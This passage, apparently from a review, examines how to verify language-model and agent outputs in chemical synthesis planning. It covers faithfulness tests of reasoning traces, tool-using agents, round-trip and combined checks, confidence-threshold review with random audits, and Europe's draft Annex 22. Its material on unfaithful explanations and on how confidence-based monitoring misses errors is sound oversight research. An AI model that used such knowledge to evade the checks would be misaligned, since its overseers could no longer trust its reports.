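Most of Chem-R's wrong answers came with traces in which the software found no invented groups. The reasoning in those traces could still be wrong, because the software checks only certain structural claims and can't evaluate explanations of why a reaction happens. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) has a clearer example of sound reasoning followed by a wrong structure. GPT-5 correctly predicted that an oxygen atom in the starting material would become activated, but then treated the activated molecule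 as the final product. The researchers chose this case to show their own model doing better, so it doesn't indicate how common the error is.

In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model filled in a template with its intermediate steps, and software compared these with reference steps. In one example, Qwen3.5 Plus named the right product but the wrong type of reaction. Gemini was the best at predicting products, with 52.7% of the questions right, but all its steps agreed with the reference on only 27.7%. So on at least a quarter of the questions, it gave the right product with at least one step that disagreed. Some of these steps may be acceptable alternatives, since other language models drafted the reference steps after being given the answer.

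A false statement in the reasoning may still have influenced the answer, so Li and colleagues also tested whether changing the reasoning changed the answer. For 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly, they replaced correct group names in the reasoning with wrong ones. This made 34 answers (5.1%) wrong, while the same kind of change in the question made 276 (41.3%) wrong. Across the three models and the tasks they compared this way, changing the reasoning made 1% to 11% of answers wrong, and changing the question made 16% to 78% wrong.

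The comparison is slightly biased against finding that the reasoning affects the answer. A changed question describes a different molecule, so the answer should change. When only the reasoning is wrong, the model still has the original question and may correct the mistake. Even so, most of the answers clearly did not depend on the group names in the reasoning.

Other parts of the reasoning affected the answer more. Chem-R often drafts pieces of SMILES before it answers. Among correct answers with such a draft, replacing the draft with a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% incorrect, compared with 5.7% for wrong group names. Replacing the whole trace with one written for another molecule changed about 30% of previously correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses its reasoning as a scratchpad. The SMILES strings influence the answer more than the sentences do, although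 a chemist would naturally read the sentences and skip the strings.

These models were fairly small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that now plan whole synthesis routes.

### Blocking the nitrogen

The third kind of test uses an explanation to predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test for general language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short function in a computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

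They also gave another language model three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that read Gemma's internal numbers, and asked it to predict the effects of such changes. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. For now, a chemist with a closed model loses little by relying on experiments with the input.

Suppose a model predicts paracetamol and explains that nitrogen is the better nucleophile, meaning that it donates its electron pair more readily than oxygen does. If this is what decided the answer, taking away nitrogen's advantage should move the acetyl group. A common protecting group called Boc does this by drawing in the nitrogen's lone pair. The chemist can run three inputs, each with acetic anhydride:

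| Starting material | SMILES | Where the acetyl group should go | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Aminophenol | `Nc1ccc(O)cc1` | Nitrogen | Original question |
| 4-Aminophenol with Boc on the nitrogen | `CC(C)(C)OC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` | Oxygen | Removes nitrogen's advantage |
| 4-Aminophenol with a methyl group on the oxygen | `COc1ccc(N)cc1` | Nitrogen | Changes the molecule but keeps the advantage |

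She should ask each question perhaps 20 times, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't simply stay consistent with its earlier explanation. If the model chooses nitrogen 19 times for the first molecule, twice for the second and 20 times for the third, its predictions match the explanation. If it still chooses nitrogen 17 times for the second, its predictions for that molecule contradict the explanation.

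A failed test may mean that the model doesn't compare nucleophiles, or that it does but wrongly treats the blocked nitrogen as still reactive. To find out which, she can ask in another new conversation whether a nitrogen carrying a Boc group is a good nucleophile. If the model's answer is correctly no but it still puts the acetyl group on the blocked nitrogen, its explanation probably doesn't describe how it chooses.

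Passing doesn't prove the explanation, because the model could pass for another reason. Protected amines are common in the literature, so it may have learned "with Boc on the nitrogen, the oxygen reacts" as a separate pattern, without comparing the two atoms. How much a pass should count depends on how likely it would be without the explanation:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | explanation true) / P(pass | explanation false)

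Suppose she thinks the explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and expects a model that really compares nucleophiles to pass 90% of the time. If a model that only repeats patterns would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is true to just 60%. With a rarer blocking group, for which a pattern-repeating model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 90%.

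She can also remove the nitrogen's advantage by changing the conditions to strong acid. A proton then takes up the nitrogen's lone pair, so the oxygen should react if anything does. If the model correctly predicts the effects of several unrelated changes, its answers are harder to explain by memorised patterns. It could still be following something that usually accompanies nucleophilicity, such as the charge on the nitrogen. Karvonen and colleagues treat their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about the network's internal computation, and warn that many are probably partly wrong. A reliable claim about the model's behaviour may be enough for a chemist who wants to know when it will fail.

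### Is a checkable explanation enough?

A chemist might reply that she doesn't need a faithful explanation when she can check the chemistry herself. Even an unfaithful one can remind her of a side reaction or point her to a precedent. Li and colleagues similarly recommend treating the reasoning as a report and verifying the claims that can be checked.

Checking an explanation's claims works well when they are easy to check and would together establish that the step is right. Often they establish much less. In Li and colleagues' description task, checking the group names barely helped a reader decide whether to accept the molecule. About 65% of Chem-R's traces contained no invented group, and 28% of all its responses had both such a trace and the right molecule. An answer whose trace passed the check was therefore right about 43% of the time (28/65), compared with 41% for all answers.

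Training a model to make true claims doesn't necessarily make its answers depend on them. Li and colleagues trained Chem-R further, giving it credit for a right answer only if the trace contained no invented groups. The share of invented groups among its claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But the share of traces that contained a draft of the complete answer rose from 14% to 22%. The model may have been settling on a molecule early and then describing it correctly. Among correct answers with a draft in the reasoning, corrupting the group names made 1.8% wrong, down from 5.7%, so the claims had become more accurate but influenced the answer even less.

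The reply also fails when the chemist can't check the decisive claim. She can look up whether an amine reacts with acetic anhydride. But if a model claims that a new 18-membered ring will close because the molecule folds the right way, there may be no textbook or close precedent to consult, and testing the claim could mean making the whole molecule up to that point. Accepting the claim because the model's easier ones were correct is reasonable only if the same reasoning produced both, and an unfaithful explanation doesn't assure her of that.

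She also can't check what the explanation leaves out. In the lithium aluminium hydride plan, she could verify every sentence about the ester, and the reagent could still reduce a ketone that the text never mentions.

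## Can outside evidence replace the model's own account?

A chemist who can judge a step on outside evidence doesn't have to settle whether the model's explanation is faithful. For paracetamol, she could read a published procedure for a similar compound, run the reaction through a separate prediction program, recalculate the quantities, or check a log of where each number in the plan came from. These checks don't explain how the model chose the nitrogen, but she can use them to decide whether to order the 4-aminophenol, provided that they bear on the doubtful part of the step and don't repeat the model's mistake.

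### ChemCrow and its tools

ChemCrow, from 2024, was an early attempt to make a language model look facts up instead of recalling them. Bran and colleagues gave GPT-4 the user's request and a list of tools with descriptions. GPT-4 reviewed the task and planned its next step under "Thought", named a tool under "Action", and wrote the tool's input under "Action Input". It then stopped generating while a separate program ran the tool and inserted the result under "Observation". GPT-4 repeated this cycle until it wrote a final answer.

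The observations come from tools rather than GPT-4, so a chemist can rerun a tool and compare the results. GPT-4 writes the thoughts itself, so they need the same tests as any other reasoning trace.

The paper counts 18 tools, although it describes 19 if asking the user a question counts as one:

| Group | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| General | Search the web, search scientific papers, run Python code, ask the user |
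| Molecules | Turn a name into SMILES or a registry number, find a price, compare two molecules, suggest a variant, check for patents, list functional groups, calculate molecular weight |
| Safety | Check for controlled chemicals, check for explosives, summarise hazards |
| Reactions | Name the reaction type, predict the product, plan a route, run the synthesis on a robot |

These tools supply evidence of very different quality. Molecular weights are calculated, while predicted products come from an IBM neural network that builds on the Molecular Transformer, so they are another model's predictions and can be wrong. The hazard and paper-search tools give GPT-4 text that a language model has already summarized, drawn from PubChem data and passages in papers respectively. GPT-4 may also fill gaps in the hazard data as long as it discloses that it has done so.

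ChemCrow planned four syntheses and ran them on RoboRXN, IBM's robotic platform, producing the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts as expected. The platform can reject a procedure for faults such as too little solvent, and ChemCrow could revise it until it passed. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone using the tools individually would probably have got the same result. The syntheses are good evidence that ChemCrow coordinated its tools successfully, but weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar molecules. In a separate task with a human partner, ChemCrow proposed a new light-absorbing compound for a target wavelength of 369 nanometres. Chemists made the compound and measured its absorption wavelength as 336 nanometres.

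*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports that human evaluators scored ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 alone 4.79. EvaluatorGPT, the language-model judge, preferred GPT-4's more fluent answers.

However, the judge and the chemists had different instructions. EvaluatorGPT had to grade only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was right, while the chemists also rated the correctness of the chemistry. A stricter prompt might have narrowed the gap. Bran and colleagues argue more fundamentally that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer. If they are right, giving the judge something to look up would help more than a better prompt.

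### A record of every action

Daniil Boiko and colleagues introduced Coscientist, another early agent, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). According to *AutoLabs*, its GPT-4 planner breaks up a goal, retrieves hardware documentation and sends commands to laboratory equipment. In one run, Coscientist used the wrong command name for a heating module, consulted the documentation and corrected its code. This history appears in the log but not in the finished protocol. *Materials science in the era of large language models* notes that people still had to intervene to carry out the experiment. A log of only the software's actions would therefore omit part of what happened at the bench.

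A provenance record goes further than a log by linking each part of the plan to its source. For paracetamol, it might look like this:

| Entry in the plan | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Aminophenol is for sale | Supplier's catalogue, with the date | Repeat the search |
| The acetyl group goes to the nitrogen | Prediction program, with version and score | Rerun it, then look for a precedent |
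| Use 10.9 g of 4-aminophenol | 0.100 mol × 109.1 g/mol | Redo the arithmetic |
| Use water as the solvent | Published procedure, with the passage | Read the passage |
| Add the anhydride slowly | Language model, no source | Treat it as a suggestion |

The last row may be the most useful because it shows the limits of the evidence. If the five entries were written as a fluent paragraph, they would all sound equally well supported.

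Later agents keep more of the record outside the model's text. In *RetroAgent* (2026), software stores the search tree, and the language model can change it only through tool calls. The model can also use these calls to list open branches or query a reaction model. The software guarantees that the stored state is correct, so the record of which molecules still need a route doesn't depend on the model's recall. *ReTRACE* (2026) similarly puts a language model inside a "deterministic chemistry harness". *Retro-R1* (2025) is another planning agent, trained by reinforcement learning. *AutoLabs* applies several cooperating models, with self-correction, to laboratory work.

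Such a record could show when the search abandoned a branch and which tool result came just before. But RetroAgent's developers built this memory to plan better routes and trained the agent only on outcomes, so its training did not reward a record that a chemist can follow. A stored state should still make it easier to test whether a tool result influenced a decision, since a developer can restore the state, change the result and see whether the agent still abandons the branch.

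### Precedents that match in the wrong place

Chemists usually ask for a precedent first. The reactions a program retrieves aren't necessarily the training examples behind the prediction, but they are real experiments that chemists can read about.

Much depends on which reactions the program counts as similar. RetroTrim, a planner from Sadowski and colleagues at Molecule.one that combines three scorers, groups reactions by which bonds change. A finer grouping also accounts for aromatic systems and conjugated double bonds. The retrieval score is log(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of distinct matching reactions, and a single match is enough to pass the filter.

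This works badly for the plan to reduce the ester in ethyl acetoacetate with lithium aluminium hydride. The intended bond changes are the same as in any other ester reduction, so the program would find plenty of successful examples. But the reagent will also attack the ketone, which wouldn't affect the match because it plays no part in the intended reaction. To judge this step, the chemist needs a precedent in which a ketone was present and survived.

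The chemists who labelled reactions for Sadowski and colleagues found similar cases. For one proposal, most of the precedents involved electron-poor rings, and only one had a pyrazole like the molecule in question. In the other, a bromine was next to the ester that was supposed to react. No published example had that arrangement, and the bromine would probably have reacted first. The chemists rated both proposals "Rather not".

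A small difference between molecules can be harmless. In *Evaluating Molecule Synthesizability via Retrosynthetic Planning and Reaction Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accepted a predicted reaction because the closest recorded one gave a product with just one extra methyl group. That is often a reasonable judgement, but adding two methyl groups to the nitrogen of 4-aminophenol makes acetylation occur at the oxygen instead. A similarity score can't separate these cases because it measures how much the molecules differ, not whether the difference affects the reaction.

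Citations can add errors of their own. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder checked references written by chatbots and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were to works that didn't exist. Those models are old, and an agent that has to retrieve a paper before citing it has less opportunity to invent one. Software can also check in seconds whether a reference exists.

Misread citations are harder to catch than invented ones because the paper is real, as with the three works cited for the survey's 15% figure. In a synthesis plan, the cited procedure might describe a different isomer or report a 12% yield. Showing the cited passage, structure and yield beside the claim lets a chemist notice the mismatch without searching the paper.

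### The round-trip check

A round-trip check uses two models. A backward model proposes reactants for the target, and a forward model receives only those reactants and predicts their product. Software converts the prediction and the target to standard SMILES, and the step passes if they match.

For paracetamol, the backward model proposes 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride, the forward model predicts paracetamol, and the step passes. Suppose the target is instead the isomer with the acetyl group on the oxygen, and the backward model proposes the same reactants. A good forward model still predicts paracetamol, so the step correctly fails.

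Philippe Schwaller and colleagues used a forward model this way in *Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy* (2019), calling it a "digital domain expert". Human experts examined 50 of its predictions and put its accuracy at 78%, close to the model's own figure of 80%. Schwaller and colleagues considered this strong evidence for the approach but acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical claims. With 50 predictions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 87%. Similar percentages also don't show that the experts and the model would rate the same predictions as doubtful.

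Liu and colleagues tested the check on whole routes. Their planner found routes to 1,027 molecules. They counted a route as feasible if its starting materials matched a route in their patent data, and judged the rest by hand over five days, using a large reaction database and their own knowledge. Their counts give these pass rates:

| Routes | Number | Passed the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, matching a recorded route | 526 | 510 (97%) |
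| Feasible, judged by hand | 112 | 89 (79%) |
| Infeasible | 389 | 185 (48%) |

Of the routes that passed, 76.4% were feasible, compared with 62.1% of all the routes found, a difference that Liu and colleagues present as a clear improvement. But most of the feasible routes were already in the records. The forward model was trained on about 916,000 reactions, apparently the whole collection that the test routes came from, so its training data probably included many of the answers.

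The bottom two rows apply to a chemist with a new molecule. Of the 501 routes in those rows, 22% were feasible. Of the 274 that passed, 32% were feasible, so she would learn little from a pass. Nobody ran the reactions, and some of the routes that Liu and colleagues rejected may work, but a great many would have to work to change this conclusion.

Shared training data probably explain part of this. Suppose the target is methyl 4-acetylbenzoate, `CC(=O)c1ccc(C(=O)OC)cc1`, and the backward model proposes attaching an acetyl group to methyl benzoate by a Friedel–Crafts reaction. The ester group makes the ring so unreactive that little product would form, and it directs new groups to the meta position, but the target needs para. A forward model with the bias towards para products that Kovács and colleagues found would still predict the target, so the step would pass. Meta products are scarce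 in the patents, which can lead the backward model to propose the step and the forward model to approve it.

*DiffER²* (2026) points out that retrosynthesis models usually leave out the reagents, so the forward model has to make assumptions about them. Its accuracy in the check is therefore probably lower than the 91% it scores on a standard test. Results also depend on details such as how the software treats invalid outputs, according to *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026). Pass rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

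That work also uses the forward model's feedback to train the backward model. This can improve the proposals, but it also rewards any reactants that the forward model accepts by mistake, so a pass from the same forward model is no longer independent evidence. The scoring in some benchmarks has a related weakness. *Representation-Guided Discrete Molecular Graph Retrosynthesis* (2026) counts a prediction as correct if it matches the recorded reactants or if the forward model returns the target.

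### Combining three checks

If one check is unreliable, a developer can require a step to pass several. Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, a wrong step has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of passing all three. A good step has a 0.9³, or 72.9%, chance, so the planner loses about 27% of its good steps.

| Rule | Wrong steps accepted | Good steps rejected |
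|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 10% |
| All three must pass, independent errors | 2.7% | 27% |
| Two of three must pass, independent errors | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass, identical errors | 30% | 10% |

Even a small shared blind spot can make a combination of checks much less effective. Suppose each of the three checks misses 30% of wrong steps. If all three miss the same 10% of wrong steps, and miss the others independently, about 11% of wrong steps get through. That is four times as many as if all their misses were independent. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 10%.

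The chance of wrongly rejecting a good route also grows with its length. A sound ten-step route would pass all three checks at every step only about 4% of the time (0.729¹⁰). A strict filter is therefore practical only if the planner can find other routes, and its thresholds must be set carefully. Sadowski and colleagues made theirs as strict as they could while still finding a route for at least 90% of targets.

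RetroTrim, which won a $1 million retrosynthesis competition, requires a step to pass all three of its checks: the resemblance score based on sequence probability, the network trained on artificial failures, and the precedent search. The network was best at spotting reactions at the wrong site and starting materials that wouldn't react. The precedent search was best at spotting products with unexplained atoms, reactions with no plausible mechanism, and single steps that needed to be two.

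Sadowski and colleagues call these strategies "orthogonal" in a conference abstract, but the measurements in their full paper are more mixed. To measure overlap, they divided the number of wrong reactions that every scorer in a group accepted by the number of mistakes made by the scorer with the fewest. The result would be 9% for three independent checks that each miss 30% of wrong reactions, and 100% for identical checks. The precedent search and the resemblance score overlapped heavily for most kinds of error. Adding the network left very little overlap among the three, mainly because it made different mistakes.

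This is encouraging because all three checks draw on the same database, Pistachio. Different methods can evidently make different mistakes even when they learn from the same records. But the test counted only errors that chemists could recognise by reading a reaction. If a reaction fails for a reason that the records omit and a reader wouldn't suspect, all three checks and the chemists may accept it. A check based on other data, such as a laboratory's own failed experiments, would help more than another model trained on Pistachio. Such data are hard to get, and Chawla and colleagues describe chemical data sets in general as sparse as well as slow and expensive to curate.

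### A language model as judge

Some requirements for a synthesis route, such as avoiding carcinogens, have nothing to do with whether the reactions work. *LARC* (Baker, Adu-Ampratwum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with tools to enforce such constraints.

Before the search begins, the judge writes instructions for itself, including which tools to use and how to score. It then gives each reaction a score *S* from 1 (violates the constraint) to 5 (fully satisfies it). The planner adds these scores to its usual estimate, *V*, of how promising a route is:

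V′ = V + λ Σ S(r)

The sum runs over the reactions in the route, and λ sets the constraint's weight. A low score makes a route less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

The judge's tools are a model that predicts whether a molecule is carcinogenic, a program that compares molecules with substances known to ignite in air, and another that recognises a named substance. With Mistral Nemo, a small open model, as the judge, LARC succeeded on 35 of 48 tasks (72.9%) with the tools and 22 (45.8%) without them. It found 43 valid routes with the tools and 41 without, so almost all of the gain came from more routes meeting the constraint. This is better evidence for tools than the ChemCrow comparison, because the judge and the planner stayed the same.

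LARC with Mistral Nemo succeeded on 23 of the 28 carcinogen tasks. An experienced chemist succeeded on 24, but took about four times as long per successful route. However, a successful route only had to connect purchasable materials to the target through valid molecules and respect the constraint. Nobody tested whether the reactions would work, and Baker and colleagues warn that LARC can produce routes that look valid but are infeasible. They suggest physics-based simulation as a more reliable check. Gaps in the patent records wouldn't affect it, but it needs so much customisation that it is hard to use on a large scale.

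When LARC's routes broke the constraint, the cause was often an error in a tool's output or in the judge's interpretation of it. The carcinogen predictor is itself a trained model. If it wrongly classifies a molecule as non-carcinogenic, the judge may score the reaction 5 and steer the search towards it. Because that score is based on a named tool's output, it looks better supported than the language model's own opinion would.

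A faulty tool does the most damage when it runs first. Suppose an agent looks up vanillin and the name-to-structure tool returns isovanillin. The later tools can then give correct prices, precedents and routes for isovanillin, and the round-trip check passes. The molecular weight is also right, because the two compounds are isomers. The log may contain a dozen consistent entries from reputable sources, but all of them depend on the same faulty lookup. To catch the error, the chemist has to compare the first SMILES string in the log with a structure of vanillin from another source.

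## Where do people check a plan, and what do the rules require?

A wrong structure at the top of a log does little harm if somebody compares it with the request before the work starts. In a laboratory, a particular person usually does this at a particular stage. A plan passes several such checkpoints before the product is finished. Each reviewer sees different information, so an error that is very hard to spot at one checkpoint may be obvious at the next.

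### One plan, six checkpoints

Suppose a chemist asks an agent how to make 50 grams of paracetamol from 4-nitrophenol. The agent's plan swaps two steps, adding the acetyl group before converting the nitro group. This order gives the wrong isomer, but the plan lists the product as paracetamol throughout.

**Target and constraints.** The reviewer sees the target structure, amount, purity and any limits, such as a ban on chlorinated solvents. She can catch a misread drawing or a forgotten limit, and correcting it takes a minute. In this example the structure is right, so the plan passes. If the agent had confused vanillin with isovanillin, this review would have been the best chance to notice, because later reviewers compare the work with the structure accepted at this stage.

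**Route.** The next reviewer sees the sequence of molecules, usually after software has removed invalid SMILES strings. Gangwal and Lavecchia (2026), in *AI-Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry*, describe a model that cut invalid SMILES from 12.1% to 0.7%, but its top answer matched the recorded one only 59.0% of the time. The reviewer should therefore focus on the chemistry. If she draws each molecule in the swapped plan, she will see the acetyl group on the oxygen after the first step and on the nitrogen after the second, although reducing a nitro group should not move it. She will miss this if she reads only the names of the steps, "acetylation" and "reduction", which look normal. Correcting the plan at this point takes a few minutes.

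**Hazards and conditions.** This reviewer sees the chemicals, quantities, temperatures, order of addition and waste. Acetic anhydride is corrosive, and the hydrogen and palladium catalyst that chemists often use to reduce nitro groups can start a fire. She can catch missing cooling or a dangerous combination of chemicals, and a hazard she misses may injure someone. But both orders of steps use the same chemicals, so she could do her job well and still approve the swapped plan.

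At **approval to run**, the approver sees the whole package, including the earlier signatures. She is well placed to notice that the hazard assessment covers 5 grams when the plan is for 50, or that somebody edited the procedure after the review. She is less likely to redo the chemistry, since two colleagues have already passed it. In a robotic laboratory, software may also translate the procedure into machine instructions and check their syntax and safety, as Gangwal and Lavecchia describe. The swapped steps would pass these checks because they are valid instructions. Once she approves them, any error wastes materials and bench time.

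**Analysis of the product.** Two days later, the laboratory has a white solid with a measured molecular mass of 151, which fits both isomers because they share the formula C₈H₉NO₂. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can tell them apart. The instrument holds the sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals that depend on the surroundings of each hydrogen atom. In DMSO, a common solvent, paracetamol gives one signal near 9.7 parts per million for the hydrogen on its nitrogen and another near 9.1 for the hydrogen on its oxygen. The wrong isomer has neither of these signals, and the two hydrogens of its amino group give a single signal near 5. The measurement takes minutes, but by now the error has wasted two reactions and all the 4-nitrophenol.

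**Scale-up.** Before a factory makes the compound, a reviewer sees the laboratory results, measurements of the heat released and a list of impurities. She can catch a reaction that would overheat in a large vessel or an impurity that the purification doesn't remove. If the laboratory relied on mass alone to identify the product, the wrong isomer could get this far. The manufacturer would then lose a production batch, or have to recall the product if the error was found after sale.

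A check is worth its time on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the plan is wrong, *d* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss it avoids and *c* its cost. If 10% of plans are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of them, and a late discovery wastes 40 hours, the check saves 3.2 hours per plan. Half an hour spent drawing the intermediates is then a bargain. If the late discovery wastes only a ten-minute reaction, the same check saves 48 seconds.

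### Sending only the doubtful steps to a person

When a planner produces thousands of steps, a person doesn't have time to read each one closely. Developers can instead set a threshold on the model's confidence score, send the steps below it to a chemist and accept the rest without review. This saves a lot of work if most errors have low scores. The main weakness is that errors with high scores never reach the chemist.

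Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. The threshold sends 200 steps to reviewers, including 60 of the wrong ones. The other 40 errors are among the 800 steps that are not reviewed. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, they find 48 and miss 12, so 52 errors are missed in total.

| Policy | Steps reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence steps only | 200 | 48 | 52 |
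| Low-confidence steps only, with perfect reviewers | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Low-confidence steps plus a random 10% of the rest | 280 | about 51 | about 49 |
| Every step | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |

Better reviewing could catch at most the 12 errors that reviewers saw and approved. The other 40 can be found only if someone checks the cases above the threshold.

A random audit does this for a sample. Auditing 10% of the high-confidence steps means checking 80 steps, which contain four errors on average, and reviewers will find about three of them. This is an inefficient way to catch errors, because reviewers find one for every 25 steps they read, compared with one for every four in the low-confidence reviews.

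The audit is mainly useful for estimating the hidden error rate. Three errors in 80 steps is 3.75%, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives about 4.7%, close to the true 5%. But the estimate from one audit is imprecise, with a usual 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%, or between 8 and 105 errors among the 800 steps. If the laboratory repeats the audit ten times and finds 32 errors in 800 audited steps, the interval narrows to about 3.4% to 7%.

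The sample has to be random for this to work. If reviewers pick the steps that look odd, they may find more errors, but they can't calculate how many remain. Reviewers also shouldn't see the confidence score, since a high one might make them less critical. The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and reviewers may do worse on errors in high-confidence steps than in low-confidence ones. A laboratory can measure the rate by including some steps it knows are wrong.

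A laboratory can also send a step for review, whatever its score, if failure would do great harm or waste much work. The last step of a long route and any step with a serious fire risk are obvious candidates. This rule catches some of the model's high-confidence errors where they would do the most damage.

Even careful reviewers can miss errors when they read outputs one at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from the normal manufacturing process. Each rating looked reasonable, and a quality team approved them all. But when the company compared several months of ratings by site, one site had only low and medium ratings, although some of its deviations should have been rated high. The model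 had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products and relied on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the same problem could easily occur in synthesis planning. For example, a planner's habit of recommending dichloromethane is hard to see in one plan but obvious when 200 are compared. A random audit that examines its 80 steps one at a time could also miss it, so sorting the results by reaction type, solvent and site would help.

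### Weighting the details that matter

Reviewers who compare planners need to grade whole procedures, because a slightly wrong washing time matters much less than the wrong starting material. Aobo Zhang (2026), in *A chemically-aware validation framework for benchmarking large language models*, proposes such a method for single-atom catalysts. These materials hold separate metal atoms on a support such as carbon, and they are easy to ruin because overheating or poorly chosen ingredients can make the atoms clump together.

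The method begins with a pass or fail. A procedure passes if it has the right precursors, the right support and the right order of major steps. If it fails, it scores zero. If it passes, each detail gets a weight of 3, 2 or 1. Furnace conditions have a weight of 3 because they largely determine whether the active sites form. Quantities and heating rates have a weight of 2, and details such as washing and drying times have a weight of 1. Each numerical detail then earns

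score_i = (w_i / Σw) × (1 − |v_generated − v_literature| / v_literature)

with a minimum of zero. Other details, such as the gas in the furnace, earn full credit for a match and nothing otherwise.

One procedure in Zhang's study called for 367 mg of a precursor where the published one used 840 mg, which gets 44% of the credit for that detail. If the furnace temperature and gas were both right and the drying time was twice the published one, which gets no credit, the weighted score would be (3 + 3 + 2 × 0.44 + 0)/9, or about 0.76. With equal weights, it would be 0.61.

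Zhang compared this with BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures that count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. They can misjudge a procedure because the size of a change in wording has little to do with its effect in the furnace. "Heat at 90 °C under argon for two hours" differs by one character from the same instruction at 900 °C, but heating at 90 °C would not make the catalyst. A correct procedure in wording unlike the reference would score worse than the 90 °C version.

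Zhang used data from 425 procedures in 239 papers to train three small open models further (Qwen, Baichuan and Llama), then tested them on 29 procedures. Qwen and Baichuan did slightly better than Llama on every text measure, but Llama did best on the chemistry. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, came last on both text and chemistry. Zhang acknowledges that DeepSeek-R1's low text scores may partly reflect format, because the other three had learned to write in the style of the reference texts.

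The rankings stayed the same with weights of 3-2-1, 10-2-1 and 1-1-1, which Zhang presents as evidence that the method is robust. Since weighting by chemical importance didn't change the rankings, the case for 3-2-1 depends on the chemical argument and not on these results. The formula also scores some errors oddly. Doubling a quantity loses all the credit, while halving it loses only half. A furnace at 720 °C instead of 900 °C still earns 80% of the credit for temperature, even if no active sites form.

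Zhang suggests building the method into agents so they can check a procedure before running it. But the method needs a published procedure to compare with, and Zhang acknowledges that a valid new route would score poorly. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 proposed making the support material first and adding the iron afterwards. Zhang considers this a basic mistake that would probably produce iron particles. That is plausible, but the scores only measure agreement with the literature, so they can't show whether it's correct. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a model than to approving a plan for something new.

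### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

A company that makes medicines can't freely choose which of these checks to carry out, because it has to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines and their active ingredients. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition to these rules, *Annex 22*. It covers AI models used in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model that decides whether a batch of paracetamol contains too much of the wrong isomer would be critical.

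The draft bars generative AI and large language models from critical applications, where it allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Repeatable output makes a model easier to test, but a fixed model could still make the same mistake every time, such as putting the acetyl group on the oxygen. For non-critical work, a company may use a language model if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that its output suits the purpose.

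Section 8, on explainability, calls for a record of the features that contributed to each decision during testing, using methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where they apply. Someone should then review whether those features are relevant before approving the test results. A written explanation from the model would not be a substitute for this record. Such a review might have exposed the Molecular Transformer's tendency to predict para products. But Kovács and colleagues found that attribution shares can look right even when the prediction is wrong, so the reviewer should also test the model on altered molecules.

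Section 9 calls for a suitable threshold and for the system to log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable. If a score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided". This filter works like the one in the 1,000-step example and would miss the same 40 confident errors. Other provisions may catch some of them. Companies should regularly monitor the model's performance and check that its inputs still resemble those it was designed for. The input check could have stopped the packaging site from using a model trained on sterile manufacturing.

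The provisions on human review apply when a model informs a person's decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly as a result. The description of the model's intended use should then include the person's responsibility. The company should keep records and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review or test every output. Pharmaceutical Online describes this as a trade-off in which less testing of the model means more monitoring of the person. In the 1,000-step example, the company would need evidence that its reviewers catch 80% of errors.

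The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company can't show this without knowing how often its own staff are wrong. Test data must be independent of the training data, and the draft discourages using generative AI to produce test data or labels. A company that used one language model to grade another's output would have to justify that in full.

Several of these provisions would be hard for language models to meet even without the ban. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, cites unknown training data, explanations written after the fact and probabilities that don't measure factual accuracy. The training-data objection applies most to general models from outside suppliers. A company that trained a small model on its own records could at least show which data it had held back for testing.

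Annex 22 was still a draft when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column on 4 November 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said in February that the draft drew about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected a final text by the end of the year. In June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI gave early 2027 as the publication date.

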